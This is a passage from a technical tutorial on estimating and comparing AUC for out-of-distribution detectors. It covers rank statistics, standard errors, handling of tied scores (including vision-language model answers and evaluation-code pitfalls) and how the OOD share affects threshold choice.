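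The connection with ROC curves came from psychology, where experimenters present a subject with two stimuli and ask which one contains a signal. David Green and John Swets showed in 1966 that the area under the ROC curve is the probability of a correct choice in this task. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) credits *The area above the ordinal dominance graph* (Bamber, 1975) with recognising that the Wilcoxon and Mann-Whitney statistics estimate this probability.

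Hanley and McNeil explained the result to radiologists. In their example, one reader had rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The trapezoid area under the reader's ROC curve was 0.893, and so was the share of correctly ranked pairs. The reader rated the scans one at a time. The calculation pairs them afterwards and takes the higher-rated scan as the one the reader would have picked as abnormal. In OOD detection, the detector's scores replace the reader's ratings.

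### What the rank test tests

Mann and Whitney designed U to test whether two distributions are equal. If the ID and OOD scores in the running example came from the same distribution, every set of four of the nine ranks would be equally likely to belong to the OOD inputs. Of the 126 possible sets, eight have a sum of 26.5 or more, so the probability of a result at least this good by chance is 8/126, or about 6%.

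For larger samples, the normal approximation suffices. The entry *U test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives U a mean of mn/2 and a variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12 when the two distributions are equal and continuous. Under those conditions, with 10,000 inputs of each kind, the AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.004. A nearly useless detector with an AUC of 0.51 would therefore pass a significance test.

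Two different distributions can have an AUC of 0.5. Suppose every ID input scores 0.5, while half of the OOD inputs score 0 and the other half score 1. The OOD input has the higher score in half of all ID-OOD pairs and the lower score in the other half, so the AUC is 0.5. Yet the rule "flag every score other than 0.5" separates the groups perfectly. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it summarizes only rules that flag everything above a threshold. Replacing the score by its distance from 0.5 raises the AUC to 1. A score based on image brightness could have a similar problem if unfamiliar images tended to be either too dark or too bright.

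Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that textbooks and software state the wrong null hypothesis for the test, and that the true null is AUC = 0.5. Grendár simulated two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, drawing 1,000 values from each. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUC averaged 0.50001, although their spreads differed greatly. The argument also relies on a theorem that David van Dantzig proved in 1951, which shows that as the samples grow, the test's probability of rejection approaches 1 if the AUC differs from 0.5 and, at small significance levels, only if it does.

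Grendár is right about what the test can detect, but the usual p-values still depend, as the textbooks say, on the stronger assumption of equal distributions. In Grendár's simulation the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, close to the theoretical value of 0.0158 for such unequal spreads. The formula for equal distributions gives 0.0129. A researcher who used that formula to test AUC = 0.5 at the 5% level would wrongly reject the hypothesis about 11% of the time. If the ID scores had the narrow distribution and the test set had far more ID than OOD inputs, the rate would approach 26%. Grendár recognises the problem and derives a different variance for the hypothesis AUC = 0.5.

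Brunner and Munzel published a test in 2000 that avoids the mismatch. Its null hypothesis is that a random OOD input is as likely to score above a random ID input as below it, and it estimates the variance from the two samples without assuming that their distributions are equal. It is the safer test of whether a detector ranks better than chance. Most evaluations of OOD detectors, however, are meant to measure how large the AUC is and whether it exceeds that of a rival detector.

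### The standard error of an AUC

Different test sets drawn from the same distributions will give different AUCs. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. It would be easy to calculate if the mn pairs were independent, but each input appears in many pairs. For example, an OOD input with an unusually low score is ranked incorrectly in nearly all of its n pairs.

Hanley and McNeil take their formula from Bamber. Write A for the true AUC and define two further probabilities:

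- Q_1 is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score above one random ID input.
- Q_2 is the probability that one random OOD input scores above two random ID inputs.

Without ties, a single pair has variance A(1 − A). It shares its ID input with m − 1 other pairs, and its covariance with each of them is Q_1 − A². It shares its OOD input with n − 1 pairs, and there the covariance is Q_2 − A². Pairs with no input in common are independent. Adding everything up and dividing by the square of the number of pairs gives

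SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q_2 − A²) ] / (mn).

Q_1 and Q_2 depend on the shapes of the distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that the shapes matter little in practice, and that assuming exponential distributions gives slightly conservative estimates for AUCs of 0.8 or more. Under this assumption, Q_1 = A/(2 − A) and Q_2 = 2A²/(1 + A), so the standard error depends only on the AUC and the two sample sizes.

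For the nine-input detector, A = 0.825 gives Q_1 = 0.702 and Q_2 = 0.746. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.144, 0.065 and 0.261. Their sum divided by 20 is 0.0235, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.153. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.52 to 1.13. The normal approximation clearly fails here, since no AUC can exceed 1.

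One remedy is to calculate the interval for log(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper limit, and then convert its endpoints back. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) recommend this transformation for their own intervals in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*. For the running example it gives 0.37 to 0.97, so with nine inputs we can't rule out that the detector is worse than chance.

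For an AUC of 0.90 on a benchmark with 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD inputs, the standard error is 0.0023, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.896 to 0.904. Even at this size, the last digit of an AUC reported to a hundredth of a percentage point is meaningless, and the digit before it is doubtful.

If the 100 million pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.00003, about 75 times smaller than it is. They give about the same precision as 17,700 independent pairs, which is still better than the 10,000 pairs available if each input were used only once. Hanley and McNeil made the same comparison for their CT scans. The 109 separately rated images gave a standard error of about 0.03, and an experiment that showed readers two images at a time would have needed about 200 images to match it.

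### The mix of ID and OOD inputs in a test set

The ratio of ID to OOD inputs in a test set doesn't change the value that the AUC estimates, but it does change the precision. For large samples the formula is approximately

SE² ≈ (Q_2 − A²)/m + (Q_1 − A²)/n,

so each group contributes its own error, which only more inputs of that kind can reduce. The following table keeps the size of the test set at 20,000 and the AUC at 0.90.

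| OOD inputs m | ID inputs n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19,900 | 0.0207 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 0.0066 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0023 |
| 14,000 | 6,000 | 0.0021 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.0032 |

The first row might describe a hospital that has collected only 100 unusual scans. The standard error in that row is nine times that of the balanced test set, and adding a million ordinary scans would barely reduce it. A test set with a realistic OOD share, such as 0.5%, therefore estimates the AUC inefficiently. It is better to gather as many OOD inputs as possible, since the AUC doesn't require a realistic mix.

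Using 14,000 OOD inputs is slightly better than an even split because, under the exponential assumption, OOD scores vary more than ID scores. If both groups had normal scores with equal spread, the even split would be best. Either way, the loss from a moderately uneven split is small.

### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

Papers on OOD detection usually run every detector on the same test images. This makes a comparison of two detectors more precise than it would appear from their separate standard errors, because a test set that happens to contain easy images raises both AUCs.

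The sample sizes in Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper assume that each method is tested on a different set of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900 at a one-sided 5% level, a study would need 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases for each of the two methods. Hanley and McNeil warned that these numbers don't apply when both methods are tested on the same cases. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), also by Hanley and McNeil, covers that situation. It assumes normal distributions and uses a table to allow for the correlation between the areas.

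DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed the assumption of normality. Their method starts by giving each input a share of its own. For an ID input, it is the share of OOD inputs that score above it. For an OOD input, it is the share of ID inputs that score below it. Ties count half. Both lists of shares average to the AUC, and the spread within them gives the standard error:

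SE² = (variance of the ID shares)/n + (variance of the OOD shares)/m,

where each variance is a sample variance, with n − 1 or m − 1 in the denominator. To compare two detectors, one applies the same formula to the differences between their shares, input by input. Suppose a second detector scores the nine inputs of the running example as follows:

| Input | First score | Second score | First share | Second share | Difference |
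|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ID | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ID | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ID | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| ID | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| OOD | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| OOD | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| OOD | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OOD | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first detector's standard error is 0.150, close to the 0.153 from the exponential formula. The second detector's AUC is 0.95, which is 0.125 higher than the first's. The paired differences in the last column give this improvement a standard error of 0.109, noticeably smaller than the 0.166 from treating the two AUCs as if they came from separate test sets. The improvement is too uncertain to count as evidence in either case.

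At benchmark size, the choice between a paired and an unpaired analysis can change the conclusion. If two detectors have AUCs of 0.900 and 0.905 on 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution inputs, and the errors in their AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the difference is 3.5 standard errors in a paired analysis but only 1.6 in an unpaired one. A reader who has only the two published AUCs can't do the paired analysis, because it requires both detectors' scores on the individual inputs.

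Another interval for a single AUC, due to Sen, appears in the literature as the "Mann-Whitney interval". Kampf and colleagues prove that it is identical to DeLong's when there are no ties. Other papers had cited the two under separate names, and one study had compared their performance. Sen's formula subtracts each input's rank within its own group from its rank in the pooled list. For the OOD inputs of the running example, the pooled ranks are 4, 5.5, 8 and 9 and the within-group ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the differences are 3, 3.5, 5 and 5. These are the numbers of ID inputs below each OOD input, and dividing them by 5 gives DeLong's shares of 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 1.

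DeLong's interval can be too narrow for small test sets. Kampf and colleagues simulated normal scores with a true AUC of about 0.92. With ten inputs in each group, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 79% of the time. This rose to 94% with 100 in each group and 95% with 1,000. The interval is too narrow partly because a good detector often separates a small sample perfectly. All the shares then equal 1, so their variance is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. This happened when Kampf and colleagues fitted a model to electrocardiogram data from a subsample of 100 coronary examinations. The training AUC was 1, with an interval from 1 to 1, but the test AUC was 0.378.

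### Video frames and other related inputs

All these formulas assume that the inputs within each group are independent, which is false for successive frames of a video. Imagine an OOD set of 10,000 frames from 100 clips of objects that a driving system has never encountered. If all 100 frames of a clip received the same score, the set would contain only 100 independent scores. For an AUC of 0.90 and 10,000 independent ID inputs, the standard error would then be 0.021, but the formula would give 0.0023 if every frame were counted as independent. Frames in a real clip differ somewhat, so the standard error lies between these two values. With a correlation of 0.3 between the shares of frames from the same clip, it would be about 0.011.

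A bootstrap can account for this if it resamples whole clips. The researcher draws 100 clips at random with replacement from the original 100 and keeps every frame of each clip drawn, then resamples the ID inputs in the same way and recalculates the AUC. The standard deviation of the AUC over a thousand or more repetitions estimates its standard error. Resampling individual frames would repeat the original mistake, because every resampled test set would still contain frames from almost every clip. When there are several scans per patient, the bootstrap likewise resamples patients and keeps all of each patient's scans.

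Each blurred copy of an ID test image is related to its original, so a bootstrap should resample the two as a pair. If images with high scores tend to keep them after blurring, the formula for independent groups overstates the standard error. This is because unusually high ID scores, which lower the AUC, come with unusually high scores for the blurred copies, which raise it.

The unit to resample in a bootstrap depends on the claim. An OOD set may contain thousands of independent photographs of only five kinds of object. Resampling photographs shows how precisely the researcher knows the AUC for those five kinds. It gives little information about the AUC for a sixth kind, and five kinds are too few to estimate that reliably by resampling kinds instead.

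*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) uses grouping for a related purpose. Some detectors train on examples of OOD inputs, and a random split would put photographs of the same OOD class in both the training and test sets, so the class would no longer be unfamiliar at test time. The paper's procedure divides the data into several parts that take turns as the test set. It keeps each OOD class in one part and spreads every ID class evenly across all of them.

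### Variation between training runs

A standard error from the test set describes one trained detector with fixed scores. But papers usually make claims about a method, and retraining the same network from a different random starting point gives different scores. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues note that results can also vary significantly within a single dataset, depending on the split between training and test data.

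Kampf and colleagues measured how misleading the usual DeLong interval can be when a claim is about the method rather than one fitted model. They fitted logistic regression models with 100 input variables to 800 simulated training examples and tested them on 200 others. The nominal 95% interval contained the fitted model's AUC 95% of the time, but it contained the true parameters' AUC only 68% of the time. Most of the discrepancy was bias, because 800 examples were too few to estimate 100 parameters well. The fitted models had an average AUC of 0.68, against 0.74 for the true parameters. With ten times as much data, the average rose to 0.73 and coverage of the true parameters' AUC rose to 90%.

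A neural network has no true parameters to compare with. For such methods, Kampf and colleagues suggest that one could define the target as the average AUC over many independent repetitions. Estimating it requires several training runs. Suppose the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and the test set alone gives a standard error of 0.0023. One run then estimates the method's average AUC with a standard error of about 0.010, nearly all of it from training. Averaging five runs reduces this to about 0.005. More runs would reduce it further, but not much below 0.0023, because every run uses the same test images. For the same reason, a "±" figure calculated only from the spread between runs leaves out the error from the choice of test images.

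## How tied scores are counted

In the running example, one ID input and one OOD input both score 0.5, and this tied pair adds half a point to the Mann-Whitney statistic U. Counting the tie differently would barely change the result, because the other 19 pairs don't tie. But a detector that outputs only "yes" or "no" can tie on half of all OOD–ID pairs, and then the credit for a tie can determine which of two detectors looks better. The tie fraction τ is the share of pairs with equal scores, 0.05 in the running example.

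### Half credit, a straight line and a random order

Suppose w_O OOD inputs and w_I ID inputs have the same score. When the threshold reaches that score, the detector flags them all at once, so the ROC curve moves up by w_O/m and right by w_I/n. The two ends of this move are opposite corners of a rectangle with area w_O·w_I/(mn), which is the share of all pairs that tie at this score. A straight line between the corners leaves half of the rectangle under the curve, which gives the same area as half credit for each tied pair.

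Breaking ties at random gives the same area, on average, as counting each tied pair as one half. Each OOD input has an even chance of ranking above each ID input it ties with, so a tied pair contributes one half on average. These averages add up even when the pairs aren't independent, so the result holds for the whole area.

*The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (Jaskowiak, Costa and Campello, 2020) gives an example with three positive items, which score 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and three negative items, which score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. Of the nine positive-negative pairs, seven are in the right order and two are tied. Ranking the negative item at 0.5 above, between or below the two positive items with the same score gives areas of 7/9, 8/9 and 1, which average 8/9. Giving each tied pair half credit produces the same result, since 7/9 plus half of 2/9 is 8/9.

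Ordering tied pairs at random gives the right AUC on average but adds noise. In the running example it gives either 0.80 or 0.85, while half credit always gives 0.825. Half credit also lowers the variance of a single pair's contribution from A(1 − A) to A(1 − A) − τ/4, because a tied pair contributes ½ instead of 0 or 1. For a detector that gives every input the same score, A is ½ and τ is 1, so the variance is zero and the detector gets 0.5 on every test set.

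### Why a tie is worth one half

Suppose a tied pair earned some other constant credit c. Let W be the share of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher and L the share in which it scores lower, so that W + L + τ = 1. The area is then

AUC_c(s) = W + cτ.

Reversing the sign of the score swaps W and L and leaves the ties alone, so AUC_c(−s) = L + cτ. The sum of the two is

AUC_c(s) + AUC_c(−s) = W + L + 2cτ = 1 + (2c − 1)τ.

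If τ is above zero, AUC(s) + AUC(−s) equals 1 only when c = ½.

It is reasonable to require that the areas for a ranking and its reversal add up to 1, because reversing a ranking should make it exactly as bad as it was good. With no credit for ties, the running example has an area of 0.80 and its reversal has 0.15, which add up to 0.95. With full credit, the areas are 0.85 and 0.20, which add up to 1.05. A constant detector is its own reversal, so the requirement means its area must be 0.5.

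If a score has the same distribution on ID and OOD inputs, it is equally likely to rank a pair correctly or incorrectly (W = L). The area is then ½ + (c − ½)τ, where c is the credit given for a tie and τ is the fraction of pairs that tie. Unless c is ½, a useless detector's area therefore depends on how often its scores tie.

### No credit and full credit

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, define a "conservative AUC" that gives no credit for ties. They were training image classifiers to have provably low confidence on OOD images, even after an attacker slightly changes every pixel. Their concern was limited numerical precision, since in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a two-class softmax can round to exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17. Strictly increasing rescaling leaves the AUC unchanged, but rounding is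 not strictly increasing, so it can change the AUC. A very confident classifier may have a confidence of exactly 100% on most ID images and on every OOD image. Half credit for ties would then give it an AUC of nearly 0.5, although it can't detect anything.

This objection is weak for the ordinary AUC, since 0.5 already means that a detector is no better than chance. It has more force for the "guaranteed AUC" that Bitterwolf and colleagues also report. This measure replaces the confidence on each OOD image with an upper bound on the confidence an attacker could achieve. A classifier without any guarantee should get 0, as the ordinary classifiers in the paper do, but half credit for ties between saturated confidences could raise that to nearly 0.5. The choice did not change any figure in the paper, because the confidences were distinct enough. A detector can also avoid this saturation by using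 the logits directly, as the energy score does.

A calculation can accidentally give ties full credit. TPR(t) includes the OOD inputs that score exactly t, so averaging it over the ID scores counts every tie as a success. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) analyses this definition for credit ratings, which sort borrowers into a small number of grades, such as seven or seventeen. Under full credit, a rating with no predictive power has an AUC of ½ plus half the probability that two random defaulters share a grade. With seven equally common grades, its AUC is 0.571 under full credit, 0.429 under no credit and 0.5 under half credit.

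Careless treatment of ties can even bring the class prior back in. Banks often report an accuracy ratio, which equals 2·AUC − 1 when there are no ties and doesn't depend on how many borrowers default. Tasche shows that with ties, the uncorrected ratio for a perfect rating is

1 + p/(1 − p) · P(two random defaulters share a grade),

where p is the share of borrowers who default, the counterpart of the OOD share π. If 10% of borrowers default and two defaulters share a grade 30% of the time, a perfect rating has a ratio of 1.033, which is above the supposed maximum and changes with the default rate. Half credit removes both problems, and Tasche recommends it for scores that can tie.

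Jaskowiak and colleagues reject giving tied pairs either no credit or full credit for a similar reason. They use the AUC to compare ways of dividing data into clusters, and they need random divisions to have an average AUC of 0.5 whatever the number of clusters. Either rule would shift that average when there are ties.

### The range that ties allow

Now suppose that someone orders the tied inputs with the labels in view. Placing the OOD inputs first within every group of equal scores raises the credit of each tied pair from ½ to 1, which adds τ/2 to the area. Placing them last subtracts τ/2. The order of the other pairs stays the same, so the possible areas run from

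AUC − τ/2 to AUC + τ/2.

In the running example the range is 0.80 to 0.85. The ends are also the areas with no credit and with full credit.

The upper end is the highest AUC a finer score could reach if it kept the existing order and only separated tied inputs. The range applies only to the test set used. It doesn't show how much the AUC would vary on another test set, so it is not a confidence interval.

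### Detectors that answer yes or no

A yes/no detector has two possible scores, 1 for "OOD" and 0 for "ID". Its ROC curve has a single point (FPR, TPR) between the two corners. The OOD input scores higher when the detector flags it and accepts the ID input, which happens in a share TPR(1 − FPR) of pairs. The scores tie when the detector flags both inputs or neither, so

τ = TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR).

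Adding half of τ to the first share gives

AUC = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2.

When a detector reports only whether each score reaches a cut-off, and ties count as half, its AUC is the average of the share of OOD inputs flagged and the share of ID inputs accepted, also known as balanced accuracy. If the nine-input detector reported only whether each score was at least 0.5, its TPR would be 0.75 and its FPR 0.4, and its AUC would fall from 0.825 to 0.675. A cut-off of 0.4 gives the highest AUC, 0.80. For normally distributed scores with equal variance, even the best cut-off reduces an AUC of 0.80 to 0.72.

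The yes/no version loses the order of inputs within the "yes" group and within the "no" group, so users can't choose another threshold. A hospital that gets too many false alarms can't select only the most suspicious scans, because all flagged scans have the same score. The AUC also doesn't show where the one available threshold lies. A detector with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1 has the same AUC, 0.75, as one with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4.

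A simple formula shows how much a finer score would add by restoring the lost order. Let τ_g be the share of all pairs that tie within group g, and let A_g be the AUC of the finer score among the inputs in that group. Each tied pair contributed ½ before and contributes A_g on average afterwards, so

gain in AUC = Σ_g τ_g (A_g − ½).

For the nine-input detector cut at 0.5, the "yes" group holds 30% of all pairs and has an AUC of 0.75, and the "no" group holds 15% and has an AUC of 1. Breaking the ties within both groups adds 0.30 × (0.75 − 0.5) + 0.15 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, which returns the AUC from 0.675 to 0.825. Breaking ties raises the AUC much only if there are many tied pairs and the new order within them is better than random. If the new order is worse than random, the AUC falls.

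### Answers from vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. Researchers have begun to use them to find defective products in photographs or crimes in surveillance video without training a special detector. They ask the model whether anything is wrong and use its reply as a score. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) measures how much detection performance is lost by doing this. Its anomalous inputs correspond to OOD inputs, and its normal inputs to ID inputs.

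Before it replies, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.56 for one photograph and 0.94 for another, the most probable answer is "yes" for both, and their scores tie. Song and Lee compared the most probable answer with a weighted score, which averages the values of all possible answers in proportion to their probabilities. For a yes/no question, the weighted score is the probability of "yes". Both scores came from the same model, image and prompt.

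They tested four models with between seven and nine billion parameters: Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V-4.5. Each model answered on seven scales, from yes/no to a rating between 0.0 and 9.0 with 91 possible values. Two benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA, contain photographs of manufactured goods and materials, and the other two, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, contain videos. The following table averages the results over all models and scales. It shows AUC as a percentage, except for XD-Violence, where the main measure is average precision, a version of the area under the precision-recall curve.

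| Benchmark | Decoded answer | Weighted score | Gain in points | Share of gain from breaking ties | Tied pairs, decoded | Tied pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 73.13 | 89.59 | 16.46 | 99.6% | 49.97% | 0.47% |
| VisA | 63.14 | 83.09 | 19.95 | 100.5% | 71.23% | 1.10% |
| UCF-Crime | 76.95 | 84.61 | 7.66 | 95.4% | 31.32% | 0.23% |
| XD-Violence | 56.17 | 67.15 | 10.97 | 95.2% | 19.29% | 0.20% |

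The weighted score did better in all 112 combinations of model, scale and benchmark. To estimate the uncertainty, Song and Lee resampled whole videos instead of frames, and the 95% interval for the average gain was above zero on every benchmark. The evidence for individual combinations is weaker, since 5 of the 28 intervals on UCF-Crime included zero. On UCF-Crime with yes/no answers, the gain was 28.53 points for a model with two billion parameters and still 10.87 points for one with 38 billion.

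A weighted score can separate inputs that have the same decoded answer, and it can also reorder inputs that have different ones. To find out which effect produced the gain, Song and Lee kept the order of the decoded answers and used the weighted score only to break ties. Breaking ties alone recovered at least 95% of the average gain on every benchmark. The figure for VisA exceeds 100% because this method worked slightly better there than the full weighted ranking.

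These shares are somewhat inflated by the two scales with only two answers, where the recovery has to be 100% because breaking ties reproduces the weighted ranking exactly. Recovery on the other five scales still averaged at least 90.7%. But on the finest scale it was only 73% for UCF-Crime and 75% for XD-Violence, so the order between different answers also mattered there.

Even when ties account for the whole gain, the cause may be a badly placed threshold. A decoded yes/no answer is the weighted score cut at 0.5, and a different cut might give a much better yes/no detector. Song and Lee used the test labels to find the best cut for each model and image category. On MVTec AD, this raised Qwen2.5-VL from 59.26 to 86.85, close to the 90.82 of its weighted score. Averaged over the four models, better cuts would close about 86% of the gap on MVTec AD but only about 45% on UCF-Crime. Most of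 the loss on the photographs therefore came from the placement of the threshold, while a larger share of the loss on the crime videos came from reducing a graded score to two values.

Asking for a finer rating has limited benefit because the models use few of the available values. On the scale with 91 possible answers, they gave an average of 13.5 different answers across the 69,634 segments of UCF-Crime. The average AUC with decoded answers was 72.20 for yes/no, 80.37 on the scale with 51 answers, and 79.73 on the scale with 91.

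The effect of ties on the AUC depends on the share of tied pairs, not on the number of distinct scores. Song and Lee ran Qwen3-VL with the yes/no question in 16-bit and in 32-bit arithmetic, and compared the weighted scores. On UCF-Crime, the number of distinct scores rose from 137 to 65,885, but the AUC only rose from 85.26 to 85.27. Weighted scores on UCF-Crime had a tie fraction of 0.23% on average, so by the range derived above, even a perfect order within the ties would typically add only about 0.1 points.

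Someone who can see a model's answers but not its probabilities can ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" replies as the score. In Song and Lee's simulations on MVTec AD, the average AUC rose from 69.63 for the decoded answer to 81.18 with 16 samples and 86.68 with 256, compared with 88.94 for the exact probabilities. They drew these samples from the probabilities of open models and didn't test commercial services.

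### Confidence stated as a number

Language models that give their confidence as a percentage also produce many ties. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label 872 film review extracts as positive or negative and give its confidence in each label. It used only eight different confidence values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the extracts. Here the AUC measures whether correct labels have higher confidence than wrong ones. This task differs from OOD detection, but ties affect the AUC in the same way.

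Merdjanovska and colleagues then weighted each digit of the stated confidence by the probability the model gave it. This produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values on each of four datasets, up from at most 12. The average AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, a much smaller gain than Song and Lee found. The digit probabilities evidently added little information about which labels were correct.

The finer scores still helped in choosing a threshold. With the original confidences on the film reviews, discarding the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold discarded 39.7%, so a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard that many. With the weighted digits, discarding 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

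### Ties in evaluation code

Ties conventionally get half credit, but not all code follows this convention. Song and Lee inspected the evaluation code published with their four benchmarks. The code for MVTec AD and VisA gives half credit, and the code for XD-Violence doesn't compute a ROC area. The UCF-Crime code adds tied frames to the curve one at a time, so the area depends on their order. With such code, a detector that gave every frame the same score would get an AUC of 1 if all the anomalous frames came first and 0 if they came last.

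For decoded answers on UCF-Crime, the highest and lowest possible areas differed by 31.32 points on average, compared with 0.23 points for weighted scores. These differences equal the tie fractions τ in the table. The average AUC of 76.95 for decoded answers could therefore have been anywhere from 61.29 to 92.61, and the upper end is well above the weighted scores' 84.61. Reaching either end requires tied items to be sorted by label, but a test file that lists all the anomalous videos together could come close.

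Most Python users compute the AUC with the function roc_auc_score from the scikit-learn library. It evaluates equal scores together and joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.825 for the running example. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe this method as half credit. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that the default for the AUC is stepwise interpolation, which would join the points with a staircase. However, the function returns 0.5 for a constant score, whereas a single step from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would have an area of either 0 or 1.

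However, straight lines are wrong for the precision-recall curve. A detector can reach any point on a sloping ROC segment by flagging a random part of the tied inputs, because TPR and FPR then grow in proportion. But a random part of the first group flagged has, on average, the same precision as the whole group, so the precision-recall curve should start flat at that level. The trapezoid method usually starts the curve at a precision of 1 and slopes it down, which adds area that the detector cannot achieve at any threshold.

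In scikit-learn, average_precision_score computes the area under the precision-recall curve with steps, while the general function auc() uses trapezoids, which can overstate the area when scores are tied. For Qwen3-VL's decoded yes/no answers on XD-Violence, no threshold that flagged anything had a precision above 52.23%. Song and Lee found that trapezoids nevertheless gave these answers an area of 74.06%, compared with 70.63% for the weighted scores. Average precision reversed the order, with 50.66% for the decoded answers and 70.25% for the weighted scores.

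## The share of OOD inputs: what AUC ignores and threshold risk needs

Because the AUC doesn't depend on the OOD share π, researchers can compare detectors before knowing how common OOD inputs will be. But a hospital has to choose a threshold for its detector, and both the best threshold and the share of alarms that are genuine depend on π.

### Arbitrary ratios in benchmarks

A benchmark's ratio of ID to OOD inputs usually reflects how someone built the benchmark, not how often a detector would encounter OOD inputs in use. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists the share of anomalies in several widely used test sets. The share runs from 0.19% in UCR, a collection of time series, to 90% in a test made from the CIFAR-10 photographs, because that test treats one of the ten classes as normal and the other nine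 as anomalous. In MVTec AD, 73% of the test images show a defective product, far above the defect rate a factory could sustain.

These accidents affect any measure that depends on π. Random scores give an AUPRC of about π, so a detector that guesses at random can get 0.90 on the CIFAR-10 test. Hermary and colleagues also compared the measures at every combination of error rates, first with anomalies making up half of the inputs and then 5%. The AUC did not change at any combination, while the AUPRC fell by at least 0.2 over most of the range and by 0.4 in places.

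They did find one drawback of the AUC. In the most unbalanced test sets, random detectors that scored above 0.5 exceeded it by about 0.25 on average, so a random detector could seem fairly good by luck. We would expect a gap of that size if the rarer class had a single member, since a random detector's AUC is then about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Even when researchers know roughly how common the positive class will be, they may be unable to build a test set with the same ratio. *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025), for example, describes a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The training sample had one such lens for every 46 other objects, but the sky has about one for every 10,000 galaxies. In other cases, nobody knows the positive class's share until the system is running. Fawcett and Flach (2005) point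 out in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that researchers then have to choose the proportion in which they sample the two classes, and that an ROC curve still lets them examine performance over the full range of shares.

### Choosing a threshold

In the running example, a threshold of 0.6 gives a false-positive rate of 0.2 and misses half of the OOD inputs. A threshold of 0.4 misses none but has a false-positive rate of 0.4. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the risks are

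R(0.6) = 0.2(1 − π) + 0.5π

R(0.4) = 0.4(1 − π).

The two thresholds have equal risk when 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5π, which gives π = 2/7, or about 29%. The 0.6 threshold is better when the OOD share is below that, and the 0.4 threshold is better when it is above. Both have the same precision, because moving from 0.6 to 0.4 doubles both the TPR and the FPR.

| OOD share π | Risk at 0.6 | Risk at 0.4 | Precision at either | AUC |
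|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 71% | 0.825 |
| 2/7 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 50% | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.360 | 22% | 0.825 |
| 0.01 | 0.203 | 0.396 | 2.5% | 0.825 |

(On these nine inputs, a threshold of 0.8 does better than 0.6 at any π, since it catches the same two OOD inputs without a false alarm. The switch to 0.4 would then come at π = 4/9. But five ID inputs are too few to make a false-positive rate of zero believable.)

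The fall in precision is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Among flagged inputs, the odds that an input is OOD are

π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR.

The first factor is the odds that an input is OOD before the detector scores it, which are 1 to 99 at π = 0.01. The second depends on the detector and the threshold, and here it is 2.5. Their product is odds of 2.5 to 99, so about 39 of every 40 alarms are false. A much better detector can also raise mostly false alarms. A lens finder with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01 would have a precision of 66% with one lens for every 46 other objects, but only 0.9% with one for every 10,000.

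*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that a model with a low false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms at the real frequency of disease, and that neither the AUC nor the AUPRC shows this on its own. If a developer publishes the TPR and FPR at the intended threshold, a clinic can calculate the false-alarm burden by putting its own π into the formula.

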